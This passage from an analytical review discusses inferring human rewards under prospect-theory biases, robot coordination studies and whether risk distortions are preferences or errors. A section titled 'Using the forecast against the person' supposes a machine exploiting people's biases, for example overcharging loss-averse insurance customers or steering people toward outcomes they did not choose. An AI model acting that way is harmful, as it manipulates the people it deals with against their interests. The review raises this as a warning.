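It also can't distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. For example, the noisy-rational formula depends only on θ · R, so changing the sign of both doesn't change the predictions. Modellers exclude the mirror image by requiring θ to be zero or larger, which assumes that people do at least as well as chance at getting what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

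Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the three odd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions people disagree on. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

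This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The accepted explanation may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. If the brain combines something like a reward with something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain both. The three odd explanations would then be slightly longer, because each would need that program plus a few extra lines.

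The argument might also prove too much. Physicists divide the world into laws and initial conditions, and they could always put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. However, physicists mostly need theories that predict what will happen, including in new experiments. Here, all the competing explanations already predict the person's behaviour perfectly in every situation. They differ only in which parts of it a machine should help with, and observing more of her behaviour can't settle that.

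The learner could ask the driver. If she says that being late doesn't bother her and that she just gets nervous about taking chances, that favours the loss-averse description. But her answer is also behaviour, so the learner has to assume that she is sincere and understands her own motives. Most people would accept this assumption in ordinary conversation, though it is less safe for biases that people don't know they have.

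### Known rewards still leave many curves

If the rewards are known, as in a game with stated prizes, only the utility curve has to be inferred. Lazzati and Metelli show that even then, many curves usually fit the same behaviour. These curves can lead to different predictions of what the person will do when the probabilities or the rewards change.

The choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130 illustrates both cases. Each row of the table below gives a curve that defines utility as money raised to a power. In all three rows, the woman should take the sure $100.

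| Exponent | 80% chance of $130 | 90% chance of $130 | 80% chance of $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sure $100 | Sure $100 | Sure $100 |
| 0.5 | Sure $100 | Gamble | Sure $100 |
| 0.8 | Sure $100 | Gamble | Gamble |

A learner that had seen only the original choice could pick any of these curves, and its predictions for the other two gambles would depend on which curve it picked. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can also happen in tasks with several steps.

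A machine that picks the wrong curve can also choose badly on the person's behalf. In one construction, two curves fit the behaviour equally well, but a plan that is nearly optimal under one can fall at least 1 short of optimal under the other. Utility in the model runs from 0 to the number of steps in the task, so 1 is a large part of the range in a short task. In another construction, the value of a single plan differs by 1 between the two curves.

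The data they collected from their lab members probably had this problem too. When they ran their algorithm to find a curve compatible with one participant's answers, it worked fastest with very large adjustments, whatever curve it started from. They think this was partly because many curves fit the answers, since each person had described their choices in only one game.

Watching people in several environments helps. If the woman takes the sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130 but gives it up for a 90% chance, the utility of $100 must be between 80% and 90% of the utility of $130. That puts the exponent between 0.40 and 0.85. If she never makes mistakes, each further choice at the midpoint of the range for the utility ratio halves that range, so five more would narrow it from 10 percentage points to about 0.3. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner could identify the whole curve if it knew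 all of the person's best plans for every possible set of probabilities and rewards.

No one can observe that much. The proof also assumes that she uses the true probabilities. If she doesn't, the probability at which she switches to the gamble reveals the weight she gives that probability, and the learner wrongly attributes that weight to her utility. Lazzati and Metelli consider learning the reward and the utility curve together the most interesting and hardest version of the problem, and they leave it open.

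### How much does a wrong model cost?

Chan and colleagues used simulated people to test whether a learner that can't be sure how people choose is safest assuming noisy rationality and accepting some error. They built 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, where every action could lead to either of two states. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The learner started by treating all 64 as equally likely and updated those probabilities by Bayes' rule after watching up to 30 actions.

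The learner's score was the probability it ended up giving to the true reward. Its initial guess gave the true reward a probability of 1 in 64. A learner that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could end up below this because it became confident in the wrong reward. For example, one simulated person in a small grid looked no more than four steps ahead. She went to a nearby reward because she didn't notice a larger one further away. The learner assumed that she had seen both and concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller.

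Using the wrong model damaged inference far more than the biases did when the learner's model included them. But the learner in this comparison used a fixed rationality coefficient of 10, so it couldn't treat choices as noisier when they didn't fit its model. Assuming noisy rationality may do less damage when the learner fits the coefficient θ, as Ghosal and colleagues did.

The learner could misjudge the strength of a bias, or mistake one form of short-sightedness for another, and still do better than if it assumed noisy rationality. For example, it could assume that a person discounted the future steeply when she really looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. This is encouraging for CPT, whose parameters are hard to estimate precisely. But the study doesn't show that CPT is close enough to how people choose, because every simulated person had a bias from the researchers' own list.

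Chan and colleagues were more surprised by another result. If the learner knew exactly how a person was biased, it could often learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. A rational person may behave the same way for many different rewards, while a biased one may not. In a driving simulation, they varied how many steps ahead a driver planned and gave the learner four possible rewards to choose from:

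| Steps planned ahead | Average probability given to the true reward | Similarity of estimated to true reward weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

(The probabilities are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses. The last column comes from a separate algorithm and measures cosine similarity, where 1 means the weights are in the right proportions.) The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward, so the learner's probability stayed at its initial 25%. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

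In the random problems, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting that was more informative than rational behaviour. The researchers chose the best setting for each bias and tested it on the same data, which favours the biases somewhat. But they also prove that noisy behaviour can reveal everything about the reward in cases where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing.

The exception is less damaging to prospect theory than it looks. This version of the prospect bias turns a gain of r into log(1 + r) and multiplies losses by an adjustable coefficient. The logarithm is fixed, so no choice of coefficient makes the person even nearly rational, whereas most of the other biases can be made as weak as one likes.

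The prospect bias leaves probabilities unchanged, but another bias in the study, the illusion of control, distorts them. It raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With n = 0.61, an 80% chance counts as 70%, much as in CPT. With n = 0.1, it counts as 53%, so the person nearly ignores the odds. Among the biases' best settings, n = 0.1 was the second most informative, after a form of optimism. This kind of distortion can therefore make behaviour more informative, though the study doesn't show that CPT's milder weights would do so.

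The equivalence between a curve and an altered reward also suggests that ignoring the prospect bias should do less harm than ignoring other biases. If the learner's list of possible rewards includes the curved version, the learner can infer that version and predict the person's choices correctly. An error arises only if someone then treats the curved reward as what the person wants.

### When small errors add up

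Errors in the model can be much more serious when a task has many steps. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate study how much a wrong model of behaviour affects the inferred reward, a question they had raised in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lazzati and Metelli cite the 2024 paper when they warn that a wrong model can crucially affect how well an inferred reward describes people, predicts what they will do or guides a machine.

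This can happen with the driver who gets a $100 bonus for arriving on time. When she applies the 1992 weights at each of the ten junctions, she treats her 50% chance of the bonus as 6.6%. A risk-neutral learner that observes how little she will give up for that chance would infer that the bonus is worth only about $13 to her. With five junctions, the estimate would be about $28.

### Simulated users who follow CPT

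Tung and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner directly. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, with seven possible actions such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran 50 simulations and recorded five features of each result, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated users then picked which of two actions they preferred. Some users averaged the rewards of the 50 results, while others followed CPT, either with the 1992 median parameters or with stronger loss aversion and more distorted probabilities.

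One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated CPT parameters along with the weight of each feature. When users followed CPT, the CPT learner chose much better actions in new scenes and kept improving with more data, while the simpler learner's regret remained higher. The simpler learner did best when users followed expected utility, because the CPT learner had extra parameters to estimate and gained nothing from them.

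The researchers suggest that the CPT learner can separate what users value from how they treat risk. This is plausible because the setup assumes that reward is a weighted sum of five features. Loss aversion puts a kink in the felt value wherever the total reward crosses the reference point, and a weighted sum of the features cannot reproduce that kink. If the reward could be any function of the features, it could include the kink, and the learner could not separate users' values from their attitude to risk.

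However, their measure of success doesn't test whether the learner has separated values from attitude to risk. It compares the learner's action with the one the simulated user would pick, which may reflect loss aversion or distorted probabilities. A learner could score well with the wrong rewards and the wrong attitude to risk if the errors cancelled out. A direct test would compare the estimated feature weights with the true ones, which the researchers knew.

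The expected-utility learner was also a weak baseline, because its utility function was a straight line. Some of the CPT learner's advantage might disappear if the expected-utility learner could use a curve. Fifty simulations per action are also too few to reveal much about very rare accidents. A collision that happens 1% of the time would not appear in about 60% of such samples.

### Learning the biases from data

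A learner could try to infer people's biases from their behaviour rather than assume a particular theory. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explored this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of the work, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person with systematic biases.

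This doesn't contradict their argument, because the method adds its own assumptions. It assumes people are close to noisily rational, or it learns the planner from examples where the reward is already known. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network, which was less reliable than exact planning. It is therefore still unclear how much this approach could help with a better planner.

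### What it takes to separate them

A shift in the reference point can distinguish the two descriptions of the driver. Suppose she has arrived early every day for a month and now expects to. Arriving on time has become a loss. To see the effect, compare arriving on time for certain with a gamble between arriving early and arriving late, ignoring probability weighting:

| | Chance of early at which she is indifferent, when she expects to be on time | The same, when she expects to be early |
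|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 69% | 50% |
| Hates being late | 69% | 69% |

If she is loss-averse, arriving on time and arriving late now both count as losses. Arriving on time is halfway between early and late in reward, so she accepts an even chance of being early or late. If she just hates being late, her expectations make no difference. The test works only if the modeller knows her reference point and can assume that her values haven't changed over the month. Someone who has started using the extra minutes for breakfast might really have more to lose by arriving on time.

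Another approach is to learn the rewards in low-risk situations and use them in riskier ones, as Sun and colleagues did at the roundabout. This assumes that the curve applies only to risky decisions. But CPT also applies it to sure outcomes, so the rewards inferred from ordinary driving may already include it. If so, the fitted exponent would show only how much more the curve bends under risk.

Observing people in different environments helps only if their reward and their attitude to risk stay the same. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 result for the noisy-rational case. It guarantees that a learned reward carries over to new environments, even if the data don't identify it completely, provided that the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others). Observing such environments removes the harmful effects of the Φ terms,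 but it can't separate v from R, because the combined reward R* carries over just as well.

If watching isn't enough, a machine can intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. Suppose she mistakes 40% of her failures for successes. If an option succeeds half the time, she sees it succeed 70% of the time. She then behaves like an unbiased person whose option really does succeed 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only their actions can't tell them apart.

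Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, but a person with strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures and continues. The test depends on the bias growing with the person's confidence, and it can fail if the bias is constant. The work doesn't cover risk attitudes. A fixed value function is more like the constant bias, which suggests that forced failures wouldn't reveal it unless they also moved the person's reference point. Forcing failures is also acceptable only when little is at stake.

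Mistaken beliefs can look like values too. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. If a learner assumes that she knows the grid, it concludes that she likes the left edge. Their alternative scores each short path by

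r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

where V is her own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards still to come. (It is a value function in the planning sense.) The learner fits r and V together, so her mistake about the grid ends up in V and her goal in r.

They prove that this recovers a suitable reward under two assumptions. Her choices between short paths must match her preferences about how she imagines the future will go, and those preferences must follow the expected sum of rewards in the long run. The second assumption rules out probability weighting and any curve applied to the total. The method can therefore separate goals from beliefs about the world, but only for someone who doesn't distort probabilities.

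A person may also be unsure what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer while she is still learning. If the observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best for her by copying her last choice, but not how much better that action is. For the observer to learn this too, the paper assumes that she is noisily rational with a known coefficient and that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then fix the sum of the rewards and recover each one from how often she chooses each action. An attitude to risk depends on the relative sizes of rewards, so the assumption about regret isn't enough to infer it.

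All these remedies supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and conclude that people must share some of these assumptions without having learned them from observation. A designer could try to build the same assumptions into a machine, and that might work well for many everyday mistakes, such as forgetting an umbrella. This is harder for risk, because people disagree about cases such as the Allais paradox, where CPT and expected utility differ.

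## Do machines that model risk attitudes coordinate better with people?

A robot working beside someone only has to predict her choices and act in ways that fit them, so it doesn't have to separate her values from her attitude to risk. A loss-averse driver and one who hates being late, for example, can make exactly the same choices.

### When a better forecast changes what the robot does

The robot picks the action a that maximises

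Σ P(a′) · r(a, a′)

where P(a′) is the predicted probability that the person does a′, and r(a, a′) is the robot's reward when the two actions meet. Replacing noisy rationality with CPT changes P and nothing else. A better forecast therefore helps only if it changes which action comes out best.

Kwon and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car waiting to turn left across the path of a driver approaching a yellow light. Suppose the penalty is 1 for waiting and 100 for a collision. The car should turn only if the chance that the driver keeps going is below 1%. In their survey, most people chose to stop in every condition, but when the light rarely turned red, a noisy-rational model had to predict that at least half would accelerate. CPT's forecast was closer to people's choices, but the car should wait under either forecast unless CPT's put the chance of accelerating below 1%.

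When a robot and a person reach for objects on the same table, a clash is about equally bad whichever way the robot guesses wrong. The robot should therefore act on whichever of the person's moves is more likely, so a forecast that shifts from 52% to 48% reverses its choice. Kwon and colleagues tested their model in a task of this kind.

### The robot that reaches for the wrong cup

A person and a robot arm stack five cups together at a table. The robot is told where the cups are and how to pick them up, but not which ones the person will take. That depends on whether the person is building the stable tower, which earns 20 points for certain, or the unstable one, which has a 20% chance of earning 105. These payoffs are the same as in the online study.

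The person reaches for the orange cup to start building the stable tower. The noisy-rational robot expects her to build the unstable tower because its average score is one point higher, so it moves towards a cup for that tower and gets in her way. It then has to replan its path, which delays them both. The risk-aware robot uses CPT to predict her choice, so it expects the stable tower and picks up a cup that helps to build it.

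The noisy-rational robot makes its mistake by acting on a very weak prediction. With a one-point difference and a θ of 0.1 per point, its model gives the unstable tower a probability of only 52%. In the online version of the study, the fitted model gave the two towers almost exactly even odds. A robot that accounted for this uncertainty could wait to see which cup the person reached for, and so avoid many of the clashes without modeling risk attitudes.

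### Ten people and one decision

For the in-person study, Kwon and colleagues recruited ten members of the Stanford community, six of whom had worked with this type of robot before. They encouraged participants to earn as many points as possible. Each person did ten practice trials, five with each version of the robot in random order, and learned from them how often the towers fell. Each then built one tower with each version while the researchers measured the time and the distance the robot's hand travelled.

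People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, and the average time saving was large, at about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between people. The robot's hand also travelled less far, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a sign of safety because the robot moves further when it has to replan.

The evidence for the shorter path is slightly weaker than reported. The paper gives t(9) = 2.24 and p < .05, but in a two-sided test that t corresponds to a p of about 0.052. (The time saving, with t(9) = 2.89, has a p of about 0.02.)

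Participants felt that they had worked more efficiently with the risk-aware robot. They also leaned towards preferring it and rated it higher for how enjoyable it was, how well it understood people and how accurately it predicted which cup they would choose, but these differences were not significant. Some participants noticed the problem, and one complained that the noisy-rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". A standard correction for multiple tests, covering the two physical measures and six ratings, would leave none of the differences significant.

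The times may also come from different towers. If the 75% refers to the 20 recorded trials, people built five unstable towers. Five is odd, so at least one person must have built a different tower with each robot. The stable tower takes more effort, so that person's times differ for reasons unrelated to the robot's forecast.

Still, a robot plausibly works better when it expects what most people do, but the study can't show that it needs CPT for this. A robot that counted its partners' past choices, used a curved utility function, or always expected the safe option would also have predicted the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues stress that their robot differs from one that is always cautious because it responds to what its partner prefers, but with a single decision, both would reach for the same cup.

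Changing the payoffs would distinguish them. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of points. She builds the stable tower until the unstable one is worth more than 500 points, while a noisy-rational model predicts that she will switch at 100. If the unstable tower were worth 300 points, a robot that knew her utility curve would outperform the noisy-rational one. If it were worth 1,000, the robot that knew her curve would outperform one that always predicted the stable tower.

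### Learning a partner's attitude to risk

A robot with one fixed model will also get in the way of the minority who build the unstable tower. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) therefore treat the partner's attitude to risk as unknown and let the agent adapt to it. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone else. Their agent uses CPT to represent how a partner might be biased.

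Bayes' rule shows how such an agent can learn. Suppose a robot considers just two types of partner. A cautious one builds the stable tower 84% of the time, and a bold one 30% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which type it has met, then sees its partner build one stable tower after another:

| Stable towers seen | Belief that she is cautious | Forecast that the next one is stable |
|---|---|---|
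| 0 | 50% | 57% |
| 1 | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 96% | 82% |

A robot that simply counted towers would learn something similar, but a robot with a risk model can apply what it has learned to a different task, such as carrying something fragile by a short but slippery route. This works only if the person is similarly cautious in the new task. The evidence for this is weak, since Lazzati and Metelli found that people's answers about single gambles poorly predicted how they played a longer game.

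Smith and Zhang compared their agent with one that assumed a rational partner. Their agent improved the team's performance and made its coordination more fluent. It also complied better with its partner's risk preferences and made the interaction more predictable. But the partners were simulated, and their biases were of the kind that the agent was designed to recognise, so it is unsurprising that it did better than an agent that couldn't represent them. The researchers suggest that the approach will work with real people, which these simulations can't establish.

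### When the robot gets the attitude wrong

Smith and Zhang also studied what happens when the robot misjudges its partner, using both simulations and human participants. They published the full experiment as *What if I'm wrong?* (2025) in *Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* and summarised it in a workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

They trained one robot policy to work with a range of risk-averse partners and another to work with a range of risk-seeking ones. Training needed no human data. Where ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate Q towards the average of what could happen next, theirs moves it towards the CPT value:

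Q ← Q + step size × (CPT value of the possible next results − Q)

In stepwise cumulative prospect theory (CPT), each possible result is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The simulated partners also choose with some noise and reason about each other to only a limited number of levels.

The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games in which a person and a robot pursue a target together and risk penalties. In half of the design, the robot's policy matched the person's attitude to risk, and in the other half it suited the opposite attitude. With a mismatched policy, teams earned less and completed fewer games, both in simulations and with people. Games also took longer, and people's actions became harder to predict.

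The mismatched robot also led teams to take more risks than a risk-averse person wanted and fewer than a risk-seeking person wanted. People who played with this robot rated it as less trustworthy on average, and their trust in it fell over time.

The human trials were less clearly about attitudes to risk. Smith and Zhang couldn't choose people's attitudes, so they tried to induce them by telling some participants that there was a high chance of a large penalty and others that there was a low chance of a small one. Even someone who simply maximises her expected reward should be more careful after hearing that a large penalty is likely. The instructions changed what people believed about the game, and a noisy-rational model given those beliefs would also predict the change in behaviour. The trials also excluded eight people who didn't behave as Smith and Zhang intended, but a working robot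 can't exclude partners who are hard to classify.

The trials are better evidence for a broader point, which is that a confident but wrong forecast of a partner does real damage. How much this counts against modelling risk depends on how often the robot is wrong. Let B be what the team gains over a risk-neutral robot when the risk model is right, and C what it loses when the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, using it pays when

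q > C / (B + C)

If the harm from a wrong forecast (C) is twice the benefit of a correct one (B), the robot has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for its forecasts to help overall. The experiment compared the right model with the wrong one, so it doesn't measure B and C separately. But a robot that has seen only a few of a new partner's choices will often misjudge that person, because a few choices rarely determine the CPT parameters. Smith and Zhang plan to have the robot account for its uncertainty and explain itself when a wrong model has made someone lose trust in it.

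### Would biased partners hunt the stag?

So far the bias has been an obstacle for the machine to work around. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, ask whether it could be an advantage, and whether people coordinate well partly because of how they treat risk. They study the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters choose separately between a stag, which takes both of them, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter whose choice is on the left:

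| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |
| Hunts hare | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Neither hunter wants to change if both hunt the stag, or if both hunt hares. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts the stag with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between the two choices. Hunting the stag then earns an average of 5p − (1 − p) points and hunting hares earns 1, so p is one third. Both hunters average 1 point, the same as they would get from hunting hares.

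Ferreira and colleagues replace these values with CPT values and solve for p again. If p rises above one third, they conclude that the bias helps coordination, since the hunters choose the stag more often. Loss aversion can help by this measure, since p rises to 45% with λ = 2.25 and no other distortion.

This conclusion is doubtful, because p is also how confident a hunter must be in her partner before the stag is worth trying. Loss aversion raises p by making a failed hunt feel worse:

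| Hunter | Confidence she needs before hunting the stag |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 33% |
| Loss-averse only | 45% |
| CPT with the 1992 medians | 58% |

Suppose each hunter thinks the other is equally likely to hunt the stag or hares. Two risk-neutral hunters both go for the stag and get 5 points each. Two hunters with the 1992 median parameters both hunt hares, because they value going for the stag at only about 0.71 and hunting hares at 1. In this one-off game, typical human biases make coordination harder if people start out unsure of each other.

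The second version of the game takes place over many steps in a canyon with 16 positions, with hares at one position and stags at another. The hunters start at random positions and can move left, move right or stay, though their moves sometimes fail. Each reasons about the other to a limited depth, starting from a level-0 hunter who moves at random. Ferreira and colleagues found that CPT hunters came to coordinate on the stag, while expected-utility hunters with the same discount factor of 0.9 did not. It was enough for one CPT hunter to reason at level 2 and the other at level 1. Coordination improved even when only one of the two hunters used CPT and the other used expected utility.

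The CPT hunters in that comparison were unusual, however. Their value function was a straight line without loss aversion, so only the probability weights set them apart. The weighting function was

w(p) = exp(−0.5 · (−ln p)^0.9)

which turns a 50% chance into 70% and an 80% chance into 88%. It raises every probability below about 99.9%. The 1992 weights lower those two chances to 42% and 61%. These hunters are optimists, and it isn't surprising that people who overestimate their chances of success attempt the harder hunt.

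Other results in the paper also count against the idea that ordinary biases help. When the researchers gave the value function an exponent of 0.99 or 0.95, which is closer to a straight line than the 1992 estimate of 0.88, coordination became difficult even for hunters who reasoned more deeply. Such slight curvature matters because it applies again at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 5 points per step is worth five times as much as a steady 1 point if the value function is straight, but only about 3.6 times as much if the exponent is 0.95.

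The reference point affected coordination too. Hunters who counted most outcomes as gains went for the stag, while those with a high reference point played safe with hares, although deeper reasoning sometimes overcame this. Patient hunters coordinated even without any bias, as expected-utility hunters did when the discount factor was 0.95. No people took part, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest behavioural experiments as a next step.

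### Biases that correct other mistakes

Tian and colleagues found that the same distortion can help or harm depending on who meets whom. In their game of two people leaving a room, a pair succeeds if both get out without a collision or a deadlock. The researchers ran 100 simulations of each pairing from different starting positions, with and without CPT:

| Pairing | Success without CPT | Effect of adding CPT |
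|---|---|---|
| Two level-1 players | Lowest, because both push ahead | Raises it |
| Two level-2 players | In between, because both hesitate | Lowers it |
| One of each | Highest, because one goes and one waits | Lowers it |

A level-1 player expects the other to give way. Suppose she thinks this is 90% likely. With the γ of 0.5 that Tian and colleagues used, she acts as if it were 59% likely, so she is more careful. If the other player is also at level 1, she is wrong to expect him to yield, and the distortion partly corrects her mistake. In one simulation, a player who would otherwise have collided gave way at the fourth step.

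A level-2 player expects the other to push ahead. If she thinks there is a 10% chance he will yield, she acts as if it were 20%, which makes her bolder. Two such players wait for fewer steps and sometimes collide. In the mixed pairing, each player already behaves as the other expects, so distorting the probabilities corrects no mistake and can only make coordination worse.

The same explanation fits the stag hunt, where optimism helps hunters who would otherwise give up a good joint plan for fear that the other won't turn up. Neither result suggests that a designer should build human biases into a robot. A robot that predicts its partner will hesitate can go ahead, and it will time this better if its own probabilities are accurate.

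### Players with opposed interests

In all these tasks, the players do well or badly together. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates people and machines whose interests conflict. The machine learns by trial and error to maximise its average reward. The paper models people in two ways, both with the 1992 median parameters. An "aware human" knows all the payoffs and chooses the response with the highest CPT value. A "learning human" learns the payoffs by playing and applies CPT when choosing.

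The reference point can move during play. In one version it follows the player's own recent payoffs, in another the opponent's, and in a third it depends on the payoff the player expects. Each run lasts 50,000 rounds, and players either ignore the past or remember the last two rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate lose 1 point each, and two who defect lose 2 each. If only one cooperates, she loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection, whether the players were people, machines or one of each. Under CPT, a player has no reason to cooperate in a single round, because defecting is 1 point better whatever the other player does, and cumulative weights never favour a dominated option.

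There were two exceptions, and neither involved a machine. A learning human whose reference point followed the opponent's payoffs cooperated about 10% of the time against an aware human. In the version with memory, two learning humans also did not defect consistently when their reference points followed their own payoffs. Waldner and colleagues couldn't explain the first exception. The cooperation probably comes from how the simulated person learns, since an aware human with the same preferences never cooperated.

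A dilemma with a dominant choice is therefore a poor place to look for the effects of risk attitudes. The researchers' set of games also includes one in which neither player has a dominant choice. The person's payoff comes first:

| | Machine plays A | Machine plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays A | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Person plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The person scores when the two choices match, and the machine scores when they differ. In the standard equilibrium, the machine plays A 20% of the time and the person plays it half of the time, so the person averages 0.8 points per round and the machine 0.5. Waldner and colleagues cite an analysis by Leclerc in which the machine's share of A falls from 20% to about 5% when both players follow prospect theory. The 4-point prize attracts the person so strongly that the other player has to play A less often to keep her undecided.

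### Using the forecast against the person

Predicting what someone will do lets a robot stay out of their way, but it can also help a machine take advantage of them. Waldner and colleagues warn that people's biases may make them systematically vulnerable when they compete with machines, and the game with the 4-point prize shows how this could happen.

Suppose the machine plays A 15% of the time, and the person knows this and has the 1992 median parameters. To her, a 15% chance of 4 points is worth about 0.77 and an 85% chance of 1 point about 0.65, so she keeps playing A. She averages 0.60 points per round, although B would give her 0.85. The machine's average rises from 0.5 to 0.85 points per round.

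The same thing could happen when a machine sells insurance. Like the driver at the yellow light, a customer with these parameters would pay about $41 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $500, so the machine could charge nearly that much for cover that costs it $25 on average. If it estimated each customer's parameters from past purchases, it could charge the most to those who feared the loss most.

Other researchers openly describe the choice between helping people and steering them. *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024) proposes an algorithm for computing how people with CPT preferences would act in settings such as traffic or financial markets. Its suggested uses include guiding people to strategies that suit their own preferences and changing their environment to move them towards a desired outcome. For the second use, it matters a great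 deal who desires the outcome. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) studies how to persuade people who don't maximise expected utility, and includes CPT among its examples. In a survey of language models in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Hieu Minh Nguyen warns more generally that a better theory of mind could help these models, or their developers, to exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities.

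None of these works shows a machine exploiting real people's attitudes to risk, which would require an accurate model of those attitudes. A person who has learned the odds by playing the matching game for many rounds may give the rare 4-point prize too little weight instead of too much. She would then play B. The machine, still playing A 15% of the time, would win only those rounds and average 0.15 points, less than the 0.5 it could have averaged by ignoring her biases.

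## Are the distortions preferences or mistakes, and which should a machine act on?

A seller who knows that a customer fears rare losses can overcharge her, but a machine that works for the customer has to decide what to do about that fear. Suppose a woman faces a 1% chance of losing $10,000 this year, and an insurer offers full cover for $180. Without cover, her average loss is $100. Under CPT with the 1992 median parameters, the risk feels as bad as losing about $255 for certain, so the theory predicts that she will buy the cover. That prediction doesn't settle whether a machine that manages her money should buy it for her.

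On one view, the decision weights and loss aversion are part of what she wants, so the cover is worth its price to her. On another, they are errors, like misreading a bill, and the machine should correct them. A third view treats some as preferences and others as errors, for example by accepting that losses hurt more than gains please but not that a 1% chance should count as 4%. Her choices can't settle this, because the same choices fit different combinations of values and biases. Researchers have looked for other evidence, such as whether the same patterns appear when there is no risk, and whether people stand by their choices.

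### Probability weighting without probabilities

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) took the risk out of gambles and left everything else the same. In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online put a value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and ten contained nothing. Under the lottery rule, the set paid the contents of one box opened at random. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. Participants compared each set with a list of rising sure amounts, and the point at which they switched from the set to the sure amount gave their valuation. Since a mirror has no risk, anyone who values it at more or less than its average loses money.

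People made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued ten boxes of $25 and undervalued 90, and they did the reverse with losses. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. For example, if half the boxes contain a loss of $10 and half a gain of $16, the mirror pays a certain $3, but someone who gives losses 1.8 times the weight of gains would turn it down.

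People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed them with risk but not without it. Easier arithmetic made little difference. Among students with five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that welfare analysis shouldn't accommodate them. On this view, the machine should not pay $180 merely because the woman would.

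### Were the participants confused?

Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarises his reanalysis with Banki, Simonsohn and Walatka. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The 25% who made none largely valued mirrors at their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of participants in Oprea's data gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% share of $25 above a 90% share, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those with no comprehension errors, the figure was 12.4%. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a much higher rate for mirrors, where 55% valued 90 boxes of $25 below ten boxes. The 21% and 55% figures presumably come from different tests or samples, but both suggest that many people didn't understand the task.

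Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train people, and that their error rate fell sharply as they received corrections. He also objects to the use of medians. Among participants with no training errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still showed both patterns, about 75% of the deviations went in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated.

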